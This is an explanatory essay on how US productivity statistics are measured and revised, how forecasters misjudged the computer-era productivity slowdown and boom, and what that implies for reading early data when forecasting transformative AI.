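# How misleading early productivity data could distort forecasts of transformative AI

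## How productivity is measured and why computers seemed to be missing from it

Productivity is how much an economy produces relative to the labor, or the labor and equipment combined, that it uses. Over several decades, productivity growth determines most of how much richer people become, so economists watch it for signs that a new technology matters. During the 1980s and early 1990s, American firms bought many computers while official productivity growth stayed weak, and many forecasters assumed slow growth was normal. Growth roughly doubled in the late 1990s, then about ten years later fell back to its earlier rate or slightly below.

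People now apply the same figures to artificial intelligence. Many of them want to know when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, given as a probability by date. For illustration, a timeline might give transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2050. A change that large would eventually have to raise output per hour, so it makes sense to look there for early signs. Forecasters did the same in the computer years, and they were wrong first in one direction and then in the other.

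### From spending to output per hour

Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. A bakery that makes 200 loaves in 40 hours produces five loaves an hour. A whole economy produces loaves, haircuts and software, which can't be added up by counting, so statisticians start with how much buyers spent. Spending rises when people buy more, but also when prices rise. To separate the two, statisticians use a deflator, a price index that converts spending into a quantity of real output. If spending on bread rises 5% and a loaf costs 5% more, the bakery has sold no extra bread.

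Suppose an economy sells $1,000 worth of goods in one year and $1,071 worth in the next, while prices rise 2%. Dividing 1,071 by 1.02 gives $1,050 at the first year's prices, so real output grew 5%. If hours worked rose 2%, from 20 to 20.4, then output per hour rose 2.9%, from $50 to about $51.47. Subtracting hours growth from output growth gives nearly the same answer (5 − 2 = 3), and economists simply do that for the small changes of an ordinary year.

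Official productivity figures are calculated in the same steps. The September issue of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the quarterly release with the headline series, reports that business output grew 2.5% in 2025 and its deflator rose 2.4%, which implies that spending in dollars grew about 5%. Hours grew 0.3%, so labour productivity grew 2.2%.

This calculation depends heavily on the deflator. If the price index had missed some improvement in quality and prices had really risen only 1.4%, the same dollars would have bought 3.5% more output and productivity would have grown 3.2%. A one-point error in the deflator causes a one-point error in productivity growth, and good and poor decades differ by not much more than that. Output per hour doubles in about 47 years at 1.5% annual growth and in 28 years at 2.5%.

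Hours worked are an estimate too. The Bureau starts from a survey of employers, subtracts paid leave, and adds off-the-clock work and the hours of the self-employed. The headline series covers only nonfarm business, about 76% of GDP in 2025, and leaves out government, non-profit institutions and households, where sales don't measure output well.

### Machines, workers and the remainder

Output per hour can rise without any new invention. Capital deepening is growth in capital per hour worked, as when a removal firm buys a second van for the same crew and moves more furniture. Total factor productivity (TFP, which older sources call multifactor productivity) is the part of output growth that measured labour and capital do not explain. If two bakeries have identical ovens and staff but one bakes more bread through a better method, it has higher TFP.

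The Bureau computes TFP by dividing an index of real output by an index of labour and capital combined. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), output in private nonfarm business grew 2.6% in 2025, combined inputs grew 1.7%, and TFP grew 0.8% (the figures do not quite add up because of rounding). The same release attributes 0.9 of a percentage point of that year's 2.2% growth in labour productivity to capital deepening, 0.8 to TFP, and 0.4 to labour composition, the effect of shifts in the age, education and sex of the workforce. Economists call this kind of breakdown growth accounting, and they weight each input by its share of income.

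TFP is a remainder, so it includes whatever the other terms miss. Better methods show up in it, but so do errors in the deflator, unrecorded investment, and busy periods when firms run people and machines harder than usual. This makes it a poor measure of technology over a year or two.

Computers can affect these figures in two ways. When an insurer buys more computing power per clerk, this is capital deepening, and labour productivity should rise. If the insurer also finds a better way to handle claims, one that the price of the machines does not reflect, TFP rises as well. Businesses could therefore buy computers for years and get exactly what they paid for without any gain in TFP.

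Economists expected more than that because they regarded computers as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), uses the same three traits and judges that AI appears to have all of them. It adds that such technologies, unlike ordinary innovations, raise productivity growth for many years.

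### Solow's remark

Robert Solow, the MIT economist whose 1957 paper made the TFP remainder a standard tool, gave the puzzle its slogan in a *New York Times* book review, *We'd Better Watch Out* (1987): "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He was reviewing a book by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman on the decline of American manufacturing. The book argued that modern business services depend on the production of goods, so a country that let its factories go would in time lose the services too. Solow found that argument convincing and made the remark about computers elsewhere in the review.

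*Return of the Solow Paradox*, by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, reprints in a footnote the sentence that came before Solow's remark. In it, Solow wrote that everyone felt a technological revolution had taken place, yet productivity growth had slowed down everywhere, including in Japan. He was contrasting a general impression with figures for a slowdown that had begun around 1973, well before most offices had a computer.

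Readers took Solow's remark to raise two questions, which Jack Triplett distinguished a decade later in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1998). Triplett had been chief economist of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles the US national accounts. The literal question was why output did not grow faster as firms invested more in computers. The remark drew its force from the other question, whether computers would reverse the productivity slowdown. According to the statistics at the time, labour productivity had grown 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.1% a year since, while TFP growth had dropped from 1.9% to 0.2%.

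Many economists held that technical progress reaches the workplace through new machinery. Information equipment rose from 22% of firms' equipment investment in 1977 to 34% in 1997, so on this view it should have brought progress with it. Triplett doubted this, because if statisticians already count a better machine as more capital, better machines alone will raise labour productivity but leave TFP unchanged. Zvi Griliches, whom Triplett quotes, went further and denied that the slowdown was a computer problem at all. He thought economists needed to explain what had happened to science and inventiveness. His objection has held up fairly well, since a technology can contribute a good deal to productivity while something unrelated lowers the total.

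### Growth rates by era

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth* divides 1948 to 2018 into six eras and splits each era's growth rate into its parts. All the rows come from one vintage, meaning the version of the series published on a given date. This matters because later revisions can change an era's growth rate.

| Period | TFP (points) | Capital deepening (points) | Labour composition (points) | Labour productivity (% a year) |
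|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 1960–73 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 1973–81 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1981–97 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 1997–2005 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 2005–18 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 1948–2018 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

The fall in growth after 1973 came entirely from TFP, because capital deepening continued at its old pace. These figures fit Triplett's view, which he reached for other reasons, that Solow must have had TFP in mind. In the boom after 1997, TFP growth rose by one percentage point and the contribution from capital deepening rose by 0.6 points. Both fell back after 2005, and TFP growth ended up lower than before the boom.

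Productivity growth in the years just after Solow's review looks unremarkable even in recent data. In *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025), a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, the index of output per hour rose from 55.1 in 1987 to 62.3 in 1995, or about 1.55% a year. Over the next three years it grew 2.4% a year.

Productivity growth in a single year is a much worse guide than growth over an era. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth* shows that output per hour grew 1.1% in 1995, 3.8% in 1999 and 1.1% in 2006. It grew 3.6% in 2009, during a deep recession, when firms were cutting hours faster than output.

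Gordon and Sayed (2024) call 2010–19, the slump that followed the boom, the slowest decade on record for productivity growth. Productivity in private business grew 1.1% a year, against an average of 2.4% from 1950 to 2009. But they estimate that growth would have been 1.9% without the effects of the recession and the rehiring after it. If they are right, a good part of the slump was a matter of timing, and the boom ended more gently than the raw averages suggest. Growth of 1.9% would still be far below the 3.3% of 1997–2005.

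The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest *Productivity and Costs* release (November 2026) shows nonfarm labour productivity growing 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, and 2.2% a year from then to the third quarter of 2026. The average since 1947 is also 2.2%. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% (output up 3.7%, hours up 0.1%), but that is a preliminary figure for three months and deserves little weight. The Bureau's annual figures show TFP growth rising from 0.6% a year in 2007–19 to 1.0% in 2019–25.

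### Seven explanations

Triplett reviewed seven explanations for why computers seemed to be missing from the productivity statistics. Computers might be too small a share of the capital stock to matter. The official price indexes for computers might fall too fast, which would exaggerate how much computing power firms had added. The heaviest users, such as banks and insurers, might be in industries whose output is measured badly. Some benefits, such as convenience, might not count as output at all. The gains might not have arrived yet, as those from electricity took decades to appear. Computers might be less useful than people supposed, a view that many stories of failed computer projects supported. Or there might be no paradox, because even a steady growth rate requires more new products every year, so a rising number of them doesn't imply that growth should speed up.

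These explanations lead to very different forecasts. A forecaster in 1995 who believed in a long delay should have expected measured growth to pick up. One who blamed bad measurement had no particular reason to expect that, since the gains could remain invisible, and one who thought computers were overrated should have expected no pickup. The weak aggregate growth rate was consistent with all three explanations. Distinguishing between them required more detailed evidence, such as capital shares, price indexes, and the records of particular industries and firms.

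### Two ways to misread the figures

It was a mistake in the early 1990s to read weak productivity figures as proof that computers did little. The rise in productivity growth after 1995 showed how wrong that inference could be. A forecaster who made the same mistake about AI would predict its effects too late or dismiss a technology that was still being adopted.

The mistake of the boom years was to treat strong productivity growth as permanent. Output per hour would double in about 21 years at the 3.3% annual rate of 1997–2005, but takes about 50 years at the 1.4% rate that followed. The same mistake about AI, treating a few good years as the start of a lasting acceleration, makes the timeline too short.

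Commentators in 2026 read the recent productivity data both pessimistically and optimistically. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, adapts Solow's remark to AI and expects no gain in the data until companies stop cutting costs and start building. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, also cites weak recent growth, but Frey's main argument is about bottlenecks and does not depend on the quarterly figures. *Q1 2026* (2026), a commentary on the US release, finds a trend of 2.5% a year, which would rival 1997–2005 if it continued. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI, and that AI has had only a small effect on the total so far.

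Both sides can cite the official productivity growth rate of 2.2% a year since 2019. It is 0.7 percentage points higher than in the previous business cycle, but equal to the average of the past 79 years.

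## How revisions changed the figures for the early 1990s

The 2.2% growth rate since 2019 comes from a single vintage of the data, and statisticians will keep revising it for years. The early 1990s show how much revisions can matter. Productivity growth looked dismal at the time, but later revisions removed part of that weakness.

### Three vintages of the same years

The St. Louis Fed keeps past versions of official data series. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) uses them to compare estimates from three dates of average growth in nonfarm output per hour between 1989 and 1995. The last two columns of the table are calculated by compounding those averages.

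| Vintage | Average growth, 1989–95 (% a year) | Output per hour in 1995 (1988 = 100) | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1996 | 0.89 | 106.4 | 78 |
| February 2000 | 1.40 | 110.2 | 50 |
| June 2026 | 1.51 | 111.1 | 46 |

Each average covers seven annual changes, the first from 1988 to 1989. The 1996 and 2026 vintages differ by 0.62 of a percentage point a year, which adds up to 4.4% of output per hour over seven years. American businesses would have needed almost five years to gain that much at the 0.89% rate.

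The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates the output in these figures, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates the hours. By February 2000 their revisions had added 0.51 of the 0.62 points, and revisions over the next 26 years added the remaining 0.11. Even the earlier revisions came too late for the official projections of the mid-1990s, which started from the weak figures.

The figure for 1996 alone moved much further, from a first estimate of 0.8% productivity growth to 2.7% in later releases. Anderson and Kliesen (2005), in *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s*, found that every estimate for 1996 published in that year or the next lay between 0.5% and 1.5%, and that the data did not clearly support an acceleration until mid-1998. Anyone who relied on the official series in 1997 would therefore have mistaken one of the first years of faster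 growth for another slow year.

By contrast, revisions lowered the figure for 1995. Early releases suggested that productivity was speeding up, but by mid-1996 the agencies had cut their estimate of growth for 1995 to less than 1%. The figure was still well below the first estimate when Anderson and Kliesen wrote in 2005.

### Late data and new price indexes

BLS publishes its first productivity estimate within 40 days of the end of a quarter, a second about 30 days later and a third about 60 days after that. In the BLS working paper *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024) explain that the first estimate is shaky because much of the survey and tax data on output has not arrived. BEA fills the gaps with projections and stand-ins such as heating degree days, a measure of how cold the weather has been, and replaces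 these with real data over the following years.

Some data take years to be fully incorporated into GDP estimates. In October 1999 BEA released a comprehensive revision, one of the periodic overhauls of the national accounts that can change definitions as well as data. *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd quarter 1999 (advance); Revised Estimates, 1959-99* (1999) lists the data added, including early results from the 1997 censuses of retail and wholesale trade and the 1992 input-output accounts, which record what industries sell to one another and to final buyers. The GDP series therefore did not fully reflect the 1992 accounts until seven years after the year they describe.

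Some of the corrections were mundane. In *Improved Estimates of the National Income and Product Accounts*, Seskin reports that better data raised estimated consumer spending on nondurable goods in 1998 by about $44 billion, mainly because Americans had spent more on meals out than BEA had thought. The data also lowered estimated spending on durable goods such as furniture, video equipment and cars by about $27 billion.

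BLS revises hours in a similar way. Once a year it benchmarks its monthly survey of employers, resetting the results to match a near-complete count of jobs whose main source covers 97% of employment. If the count is 1% higher than the survey estimate, estimated hours rise by about 1%, and output per hour falls by about 1% unless the output figure changes too. BLS sets the March total equal to the count and recalculates later months from that new base. It phases in the correction over the eleven months before March, from a twelfth in the previous April to eleven-twelfths in February.

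These corrections have become smaller. Anderson and Kliesen cite an average benchmark change in payroll employment of 0.2% for 1984–2004, a third of the average for the previous twenty years. Glaser and colleagues note that revisions to the level of hours were still considerably larger in the late 1990s than after 2000, and suggest that the employer survey's old sampling method may be the reason.

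New price indexes raised output growth as well. BEA already used geometric-mean price indexes to deflate consumer spending from 1995 onward, and in 1999 it extended them back to 1978. If two brands of coffee cost $1 each and one rises to $1.21, an ordinary average of the two price changes gives inflation of 10.5%. The geometric mean, the square root of 1.21 × 1.00, gives 10%, which makes some allowance for shoppers who switch to the cheaper brand. Lower measured inflation means more real output for the same spending. Because the accounts had previously used the geometric mean only from 1995, growth in earlier years had looked too weak by comparison.

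BEA also changed how it measures the bank services that customers do not pay for directly. The new measure includes cash-machine transactions and electronic transfers, and BEA judged that it captured the industry's productivity growth better. For 1992–98 the revision raised annual real GDP growth by 0.4 percentage points, from 3.2% to 3.6%. About 0.3 points came from higher estimates of spending in dollars and about 0.1 from lower inflation, so the combined effect of the price changes was modest.

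### Software as investment

The best-known change of 1999 was to the definition of investment. Until then, BEA counted software as investment only if it came built into a machine. It treated a program that a business bought separately as an input to production, like electricity, and excluded it from final output. Suppose a bakery sells $200 of bread and pays a software firm $5 for a stock-keeping program. The old accounts recorded $200 of final output because they treated the program as used up in making the bread, while the new accounts record $205.

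BEA's *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* (2000) describes the software spending that the agency added to investment. Packaged programs made up 26% of software investment in 1998, custom programs from outside suppliers 40%, and programs that organisations wrote for their own use 34%. BEA valued the in-house programs at production cost and left out maintenance and repairs, including work on the Y2K date problem.

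Sources disagree about whether this raised only the level of output or its growth as well. Glaser and colleagues describe the effect on levels as significant and the revisions to growth rates as small. In a back-of-the-envelope calculation, the St. Louis Fed (1999) estimated that it added about 0.1 percentage points a year to real GDP growth between 1991 and 1999. BEA's *Summary of Improvements in the Upcoming Comprehensive Revision* (1999), published before the revision, predicted an increase in both. BEA later reported that software contributed 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points to average annual growth in real GDP over 1989–98.

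The software change raised both the level and the growth rate of GDP. Adding a new component to GDP raises the level by the size of the component, but it raises growth only if the component grows faster than everything else. The increase in growth is roughly the component's share of GDP multiplied by the difference in growth rates. Seskin's tables show that the software change added about $152 billion, or 1.7%, to GDP in 1998. Real software investment grew 13.4% a year from 1992 to 1998, while GDP grew 3.6%, a difference of 9.8 points. Multiplying that difference by 1.7% gives about 0.17 of a point a year, which is within BEA's range.

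The St. Louis Fed's lower figure counts only private software investment, which was 1.4% of GDP, so some of the disagreement is about what to include. The rest is about whether an effect of 0.15 to 0.20 of a percentage point is small. It is much smaller than the usual revision to a single quarter, but it recurs every year and equals roughly a third of the 0.51-point upward revision to productivity growth between the 1996 and 2000 vintages. The true share could be somewhat higher, because nonfarm business is only about three-quarters of GDP and most of the new software investment was in that sector.

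Even BEA's estimate depends on the assumption that programmers did not get more efficient with practice. BEA tied the price of in-house software to programmers' pay and other costs. On that basis, the price of in-house business software rose 4.1% a year from 1959 to 1998, while the price of packaged software fell 10.1% a year. If in-house programmers did become more efficient, software investment grew faster than the accounts show, and the effect on GDP growth was larger.

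### What the 1999 revision did to each year

Seskin's figures for real GDP growth before and after the revision show that it raised estimated growth evenly across the decade. The averages are calculated from the annual figures.

| Year | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| 1990 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 1991 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| 1992 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
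| 1993 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| 1994 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 1995 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| **Average 1989–95** | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 1996 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| 1997 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 1998 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| **Average 1996–98** | 3.7 | 4.2 | 0.4 |

If almost all of the 0.4-point increase for 1989–95 fell on nonfarm business, output there grew about half a point a year faster than BEA had estimated. Productivity growth rose by about the same amount between the 1996 and 2000 vintages. The 1999 revision can therefore account for nearly all of that rise, and the annual revisions and hours benchmarks of those years would have had little net effect.

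The revision raised GDP growth by the same amount before and after 1995, so growth sped up by 1.7 points between the two periods in both the old and new figures. It therefore did not uncover a computer boom hidden in the early 1990s.

The revision did change where the growth appeared to come from. Anderson and Kliesen cite an article from just before the revision which estimated that service industries had contributed nothing to total factor productivity growth. Using the revised data, William Gullickson and Michael Harper estimated in 2002 that industries outside manufacturing had contributed half a percentage point a year in 1990–95. This matters for judging how computers affected productivity, because many of the heaviest users of computers were service firms.

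### Why productivity changes more than output

Revisions are a bigger problem for productivity than for GDP or employment. One reason, given in Jacobs and van Norden's *Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?* (2016), is that firms usually add workers and machines when they produce more. Productivity growth therefore varies less than output growth, and an error of a given size matters more. Suppose initial estimates show output growing 3%, hours 2% and productivity 1%. If BEA later raises output growth to 3.5% and the estimate for hours doesn't change, estimated output growth rises by a sixth and estimated productivity growth by half.

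Their other reason is that the errors in output and hours do not cancel out. Output and hours rise together in a boom, and revising both up by the same percentage would leave productivity unchanged. But revisions to output and inputs are less closely related than the estimates themselves. Output figures come from sales, tax and trade data, while hours figures come from employer surveys, and the two are corrected on different schedules.

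The revisions since 1994 that Anderson and Kliesen tabulated fit this explanation. On average, ignoring sign, the agencies revised output growth by 0.26 of a percentage point, hours growth by 0.19 and productivity growth by 0.32. If revisions to output and hours were unrelated and followed a bell curve, the expected productivity revision would also be 0.32, the square root of 0.26² + 0.19². Errors in output and hours therefore seem to offset each other little when productivity is calculated.

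Productivity also changes more because the headline series leaves out government, households and most non-profits, whose output BEA revises much less than the rest.

### The error band around a first estimate

Glaser and colleagues compared BLS's first estimate of productivity growth for every quarter from 2000 to 2015 with the estimate in force about five years later, when most revisions had stopped. The average change, ignoring sign, was 1.64 percentage points, which is large beside a typical growth rate of about 2%. The change is this large partly because BLS states a quarter's growth as a yearly rate, which multiplies it by about four. A 0.4% correction to output per hour in one quarter therefore becomes a 1.6-point revision.

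First estimates in those years were slightly too high, and revisions lowered them by 0.32 of a point on average. The estimates rose by an average of 0.13 of a point over the first three months, then fell by 0.45. Glaser and colleagues think the two stages have different causes. Early revisions replace projections with real data, while later ones come mostly from changes in BEA's methods, sources and definitions, as with software in 1999, so the final figure may measure something slightly different from the first.

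BLS has printed an error band in its productivity releases since 2021. About 80% of the time, the third estimate of quarterly growth has differed from the first by between −1.0 and +1.4 points. The first estimates for 2026 carry the same uncertainty. The band covers only the first three months of revisions. The five-year revisions in Glaser and colleagues' data have a standard deviation of 2.17 points. If those revisions follow a bell curve, about 80% of them fall between −3.1 and +2.5 points, a range more than twice as wide as the BLS band.

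Revisions change year-over-year growth much less than the quarterly rate. In BLS's figures for 2000–19, the first three months of revisions changed year-over-year growth by between −0.5 and +0.4 percentage points 80% of the time. Revisions turned a quarterly rise into a fall, or a fall into a rise, in 7 of 79 quarters.

### What revisions cannot settle

Even if the first estimate for 1996 had been the correct 2.7%, a forecaster in 1997 would still have needed data from later years to tell whether it was one good year or the start of a faster trend.

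Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, estimated how much of the uncertainty is of this kind. They fitted a statistical model to 408 vintages of output per hour published between 1968 and 2023. The model splits each year's growth into a slowly drifting trend and a temporary cycle, and allows for errors in every release. They measured how the variance of the trend estimate for a given year shrinks as data arrive.

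The first figure for a year leaves 81% of the uncertainty that existed just before it was published. All the revisions to that year's figure reduce this to 67%, and 12 more years of productivity data reduce it to 26%. Data from later years therefore resolve more of the uncertainty than the first figure and all its revisions combined. For total factor productivity, 78% is left after all revisions and 36% after 12 more years of data.

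These numbers depend on the model, which uses a simple trend and cycle and no data on technology or investment. But official estimates have changed similarly. The Congressional Budget Office first estimated trend growth in total factor productivity for 1999 at 1.3%, then in 2021 at 2.6% to 2.7%. Goto and colleagues compared the Budget Office's figures for 2000 and 2010 with the official estimates of actual growth, and concluded that the Budget Office had mostly changed its view of how far the economy had been from its potential.

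The model's estimates also show turning points a few years late, and they sometimes show false ones around recessions. Forecasters who wait for the trend estimate to move will therefore usually be late, and if they react to its first movement they will sometimes be wrong.

### Which way revisions go

The 1999 revision raised growth, but other revisions do not support the assumption that weak productivity figures will always improve later. In 2001 BEA cut its estimate of real GDP growth for 2000 from 5.0% to 4.1%. BEA's *Survey of Current Business* (2001) reports that average growth over the whole period of that revision fell from 4.5% to 4.2%, and Anderson and Kliesen found that the revision lowered three-year productivity growth by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. *Improved Estimates of the National Income and Product Accounts for 1929–2002* (Seskin and Larkins, 2004) reports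 that the comprehensive revision of 2003 left long-run GDP growth the same or virtually the same.

The average direction of revisions also depends on the period. In Anderson and Kliesen's data for 1985–2005, the average revision to quarterly nonfarm productivity growth was +0.34 percentage points, close in size but opposite in sign to the −0.32 that Glaser and colleagues found for 2000–15. BLS looked for a systematic bias in the early revisions and found none. The estimate for a single year can also be revised down and then up. The first estimate for 1973 was about 3%, later vintages cut it sharply, and by 2005 it was higher than at the start. Anderson and Kliesen think BEA's switch to chain weights in 1996 contributed a good deal to these changes. Chain weights value output at prices from the years being compared, while the old method used the prices of one fixed year.

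The revised record still shows a slowdown. In the growth accounts in Issues in Science and Technology's *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, which count software as investment and cover more than the business sector, labour productivity grew 2.82% a year in 1948–73, 1.26% in 1973–90 and 1.19% in 1990–95. In the June 2026 vintage, nonfarm productivity grew an average of 1.51% a year in 1989–95, about half the 3.0% rate of 1960–73. A forecaster in 1996 with the 2026 figures would have been less gloomy about the recent past, but would have found no sign in the data up to 1995 of the 3.3% annual growth of 1997–2005.

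## How forecasters misread the computer years

Forecasters in the mid-1990s had worse figures than that, and nearly all projected that the slow growth of the previous two decades would continue. By 2001 they had roughly doubled their growth projections, a few years before growth fell back.

The projections below are for annual growth in labour productivity. Edge, Laubach and Williams collected most of them in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (2004), and the rest come from Anderson and Kliesen. The results for 1997–2005 and 2005–18 are the Bureau of Labor Statistics' averages for those periods, and the others are averages of the annual figures published by early 2004.

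| Date | Forecaster | Projection (% a year) | Result (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1996 | Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2, to the end of 2002 | 2.7 in 1996–2002 |
| January 1997 | Congressional Budget Office | 1.15, for ten years | 3.3 in 1997–2005 |
| 1997 | Alan Blinder | 1.1, long-run trend | 3.3 in 1997–2005 |
| 1999 | Robert Gordon | 1.85, long-run trend | 3.3 in 1997–2005 |
| 2000 | Robert Gordon | 2.25, long-run trend | 3.3 in 1997–2005, then 1.4 in 2005–18 |
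| January 2001 | Congressional Budget Office | 2.7, for ten years | 3.7 in 2001–03, then 1.4 in 2005–18 |
| 2003 | Robert Gordon | 2.5, long-run trend | 1.4 in 2005–18 |

The forecasters projected a trend that excludes the business cycle, while the actual results include it. This difference explains some of the gap in any one row, but it is much too small to explain the early errors. If output per hour had grown 1.15% a year from 1997 to 2005, it would have ended about 15% below its actual level.

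### Why 1.1% looked prudent

Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, set out the reasoning in *The Speed Limit* (The American Prospect, 1997). An economy's long-run growth rate is the growth of its labour force plus the growth of output per hour. Blinder put each at about 1.1%, totalling 2.2%. Blinder used the average since 1973 for the productivity figure, writing that "a prudent forecaster would extrapolate that behavior". Most economists agreed. The Clinton administration and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) were then arguing over whether the economy could grow 2.3% a year or 2.1%.

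Politicians and business leaders who expected 3.5% growth pointed to computers and corporate restructuring, and said the statistics must be wrong. Blinder answered that output grew 1.9% a year between 1990 and 1995. If output per hour had been growing 2.4%, firms would have needed fewer hours of work each year, yet payrolls grew by almost eight million jobs.

This check can't catch an error in output itself, and the 1999 revision showed there had been one. Blinder had allowed for something like this. He found it unbelievable that total factor productivity had not grown at all since about 1977, as the official data implied, and thought true output growth might be 3%. But if the statistics had always understated growth by the same amount, growth had not sped up. Anyone claiming a recent surge had to explain why the error had suddenly become worse, and nobody had.

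Most of this argument was sound, since the 1999 revision did raise growth about equally before and after 1995. But Blinder relied on the official 1996 figure, which was far too low. He accepted that a computer miracle might come, but "around the next corner, not the last one". In the revised figures, growth had already picked up when he wrote.

Optimists writing in The American Prospect had a different objection, that the Federal Reserve, the White House and CBO might be setting growth rates rather than forecasting them. They reasoned that a central bank that believes in a low limit on growth will raise interest rates when the economy exceeds it. But the Fed let growth exceed that limit, partly because its chairman did not believe the productivity data.

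### How slowly forecasters learned

Edge and colleagues tested whether a simple rule could reproduce the forecasters' numbers. Each year the rule moves the old estimate of the trend 11.5% of the way towards the latest year's growth. Suppose the old estimate is 1.2% and productivity grows 2.7%. The gap is 1.5 points, 11.5% of that is 0.17, and the new estimate is about 1.4%. If the trend rises permanently, the estimate takes almost six years to cover half of the change.

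The table compares the rule with the average answer in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a poll of private economists. The faster rule moves 21.9% of the way each year.

| Estimate made early in | Survey (%) | Rule, data of the time (%) | Rule, data revised to 2004 (%) | Faster rule, data of the time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1997 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
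| 1999 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 2000 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 2001 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 2004 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The survey's levels are a little higher than the rule's, perhaps because its question covers a broader measure of productivity, but the changes match well. Both series dip in 1997 and jump in 2000. The rule uses only past productivity growth, so the forecasts look like ones made without any knowledge of computers. The forecasters may still have thought about computers at length and decided that the subject didn't justify a different number.

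Better data would have only partly corrected the estimates. With the revised figures, the rule gives 1.7% in 1997 instead of 1.0%. But it still gives only 1.8% in 1999, when output per hour was growing much faster, because the rule adjusts slowly to new data.

Faster learning would not have solved the problem either. The faster rule gives 0.8% in 1997, just as the boom was starting, and 3.2% in 2004, just before it ended. Productivity growth typically swings from year to year by about as much as the shifts in trend that forecasters hoped to detect. The right weight to put on a new year's figure is also uncertain. One estimate that Edge and colleagues cite has a 90% confidence interval that includes zero, and a weight of zero would mean that the trend never changes.

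In the 1970s, forecasters had erred in the other direction. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, estimated trend productivity growth at 2.8% in 1970, just before growth slowed. It cut the estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. CBO (2002) found that forecasters in general kept assuming the old trend through the mid-to-late 1970s.

Some economists have looked for quicker ways to detect changes in the productivity trend, and Jacobs and van Norden (2010) review several in *Lessons From the Latest Data on U.S. Productivity*. James Kahn and Robert Rich proposed a method that detects changes quickly but assumes that the trend can take only two values, high or low, and that several economic series switch together. Jacobs and van Norden consider those assumptions hard to justify, and note that the method's assessment of a given year can change substantially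 for several years afterwards. Most of the other work they review finds that important changes in trend become visible only after several years.

### Greenspan's case against the data

Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, doubted the official productivity figures long before most forecasters did. Anderson and Kliesen (2011), in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?*, follow the argument through the transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. This mattered to the committee because when output per hour rises quickly, firms can raise pay without raising prices, so the Fed has less need to slow the economy.

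In December 1992 Greenspan suggested to the committee that computers had done little for productivity because firms had lacked the software to use them, and that this had changed in the previous five or six years. He cited a breakfast with manufacturing executives and Microsoft's share price. Three years later he offered a broader hypothesis, drawing on the economic historian Paul David's work on how slowly firms had reorganised around electric power. Greenspan said one would expect to see the effect of computers in the productivity data, but "the data are lousy". For example, statisticians did not count in-house training as investment. He added that it might be five to ten years before anyone knew whether the hypothesis was right.

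Greenspan's best evidence that productivity was growing faster than the statistics showed was an inference from pay, profits and prices. A firm's price has to cover its labour cost per unit and its margin. If hourly pay rises 4% and the firm neither raises its prices nor accepts a lower margin, its workers must be producing more per hour. In the mid-1990s, pay and margins were both rising while inflation stayed low. Later figures for nonfinancial corporations have the same pattern. Over the four quarters of 1998, pay per hour rose 4%, output per hour 3.8%, and labour cost per unit only 0.2%.

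He also looked at orders for high-tech equipment, which had picked up in 1993 although the economy was sluggish. He took this as a sign that plant managers expected high returns. He preferred data on manufacturing and nonfinancial corporations to the broad business total. Anderson and Kliesen's revision figures partly support that preference, since the corporate series has been revised less than the nonfarm one.

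Alan Greenspan's strongest argument about measurement came from the service industries. In 1996 he asked two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to break the official figures down by sector. They found that measured productivity in unincorporated service businesses had been falling about half a percent a year for two decades, which few people thought plausible. The dollar value of sales was probably about right, so the likely source of error was the price indexes. In 2005 Anderson and Kliesen wrote that the study had confirmed the official picture, and in 2011 that it had exposed the limits of the data. Both descriptions can be true, because a study can reproduce a total and still show that one of its components is implausible.

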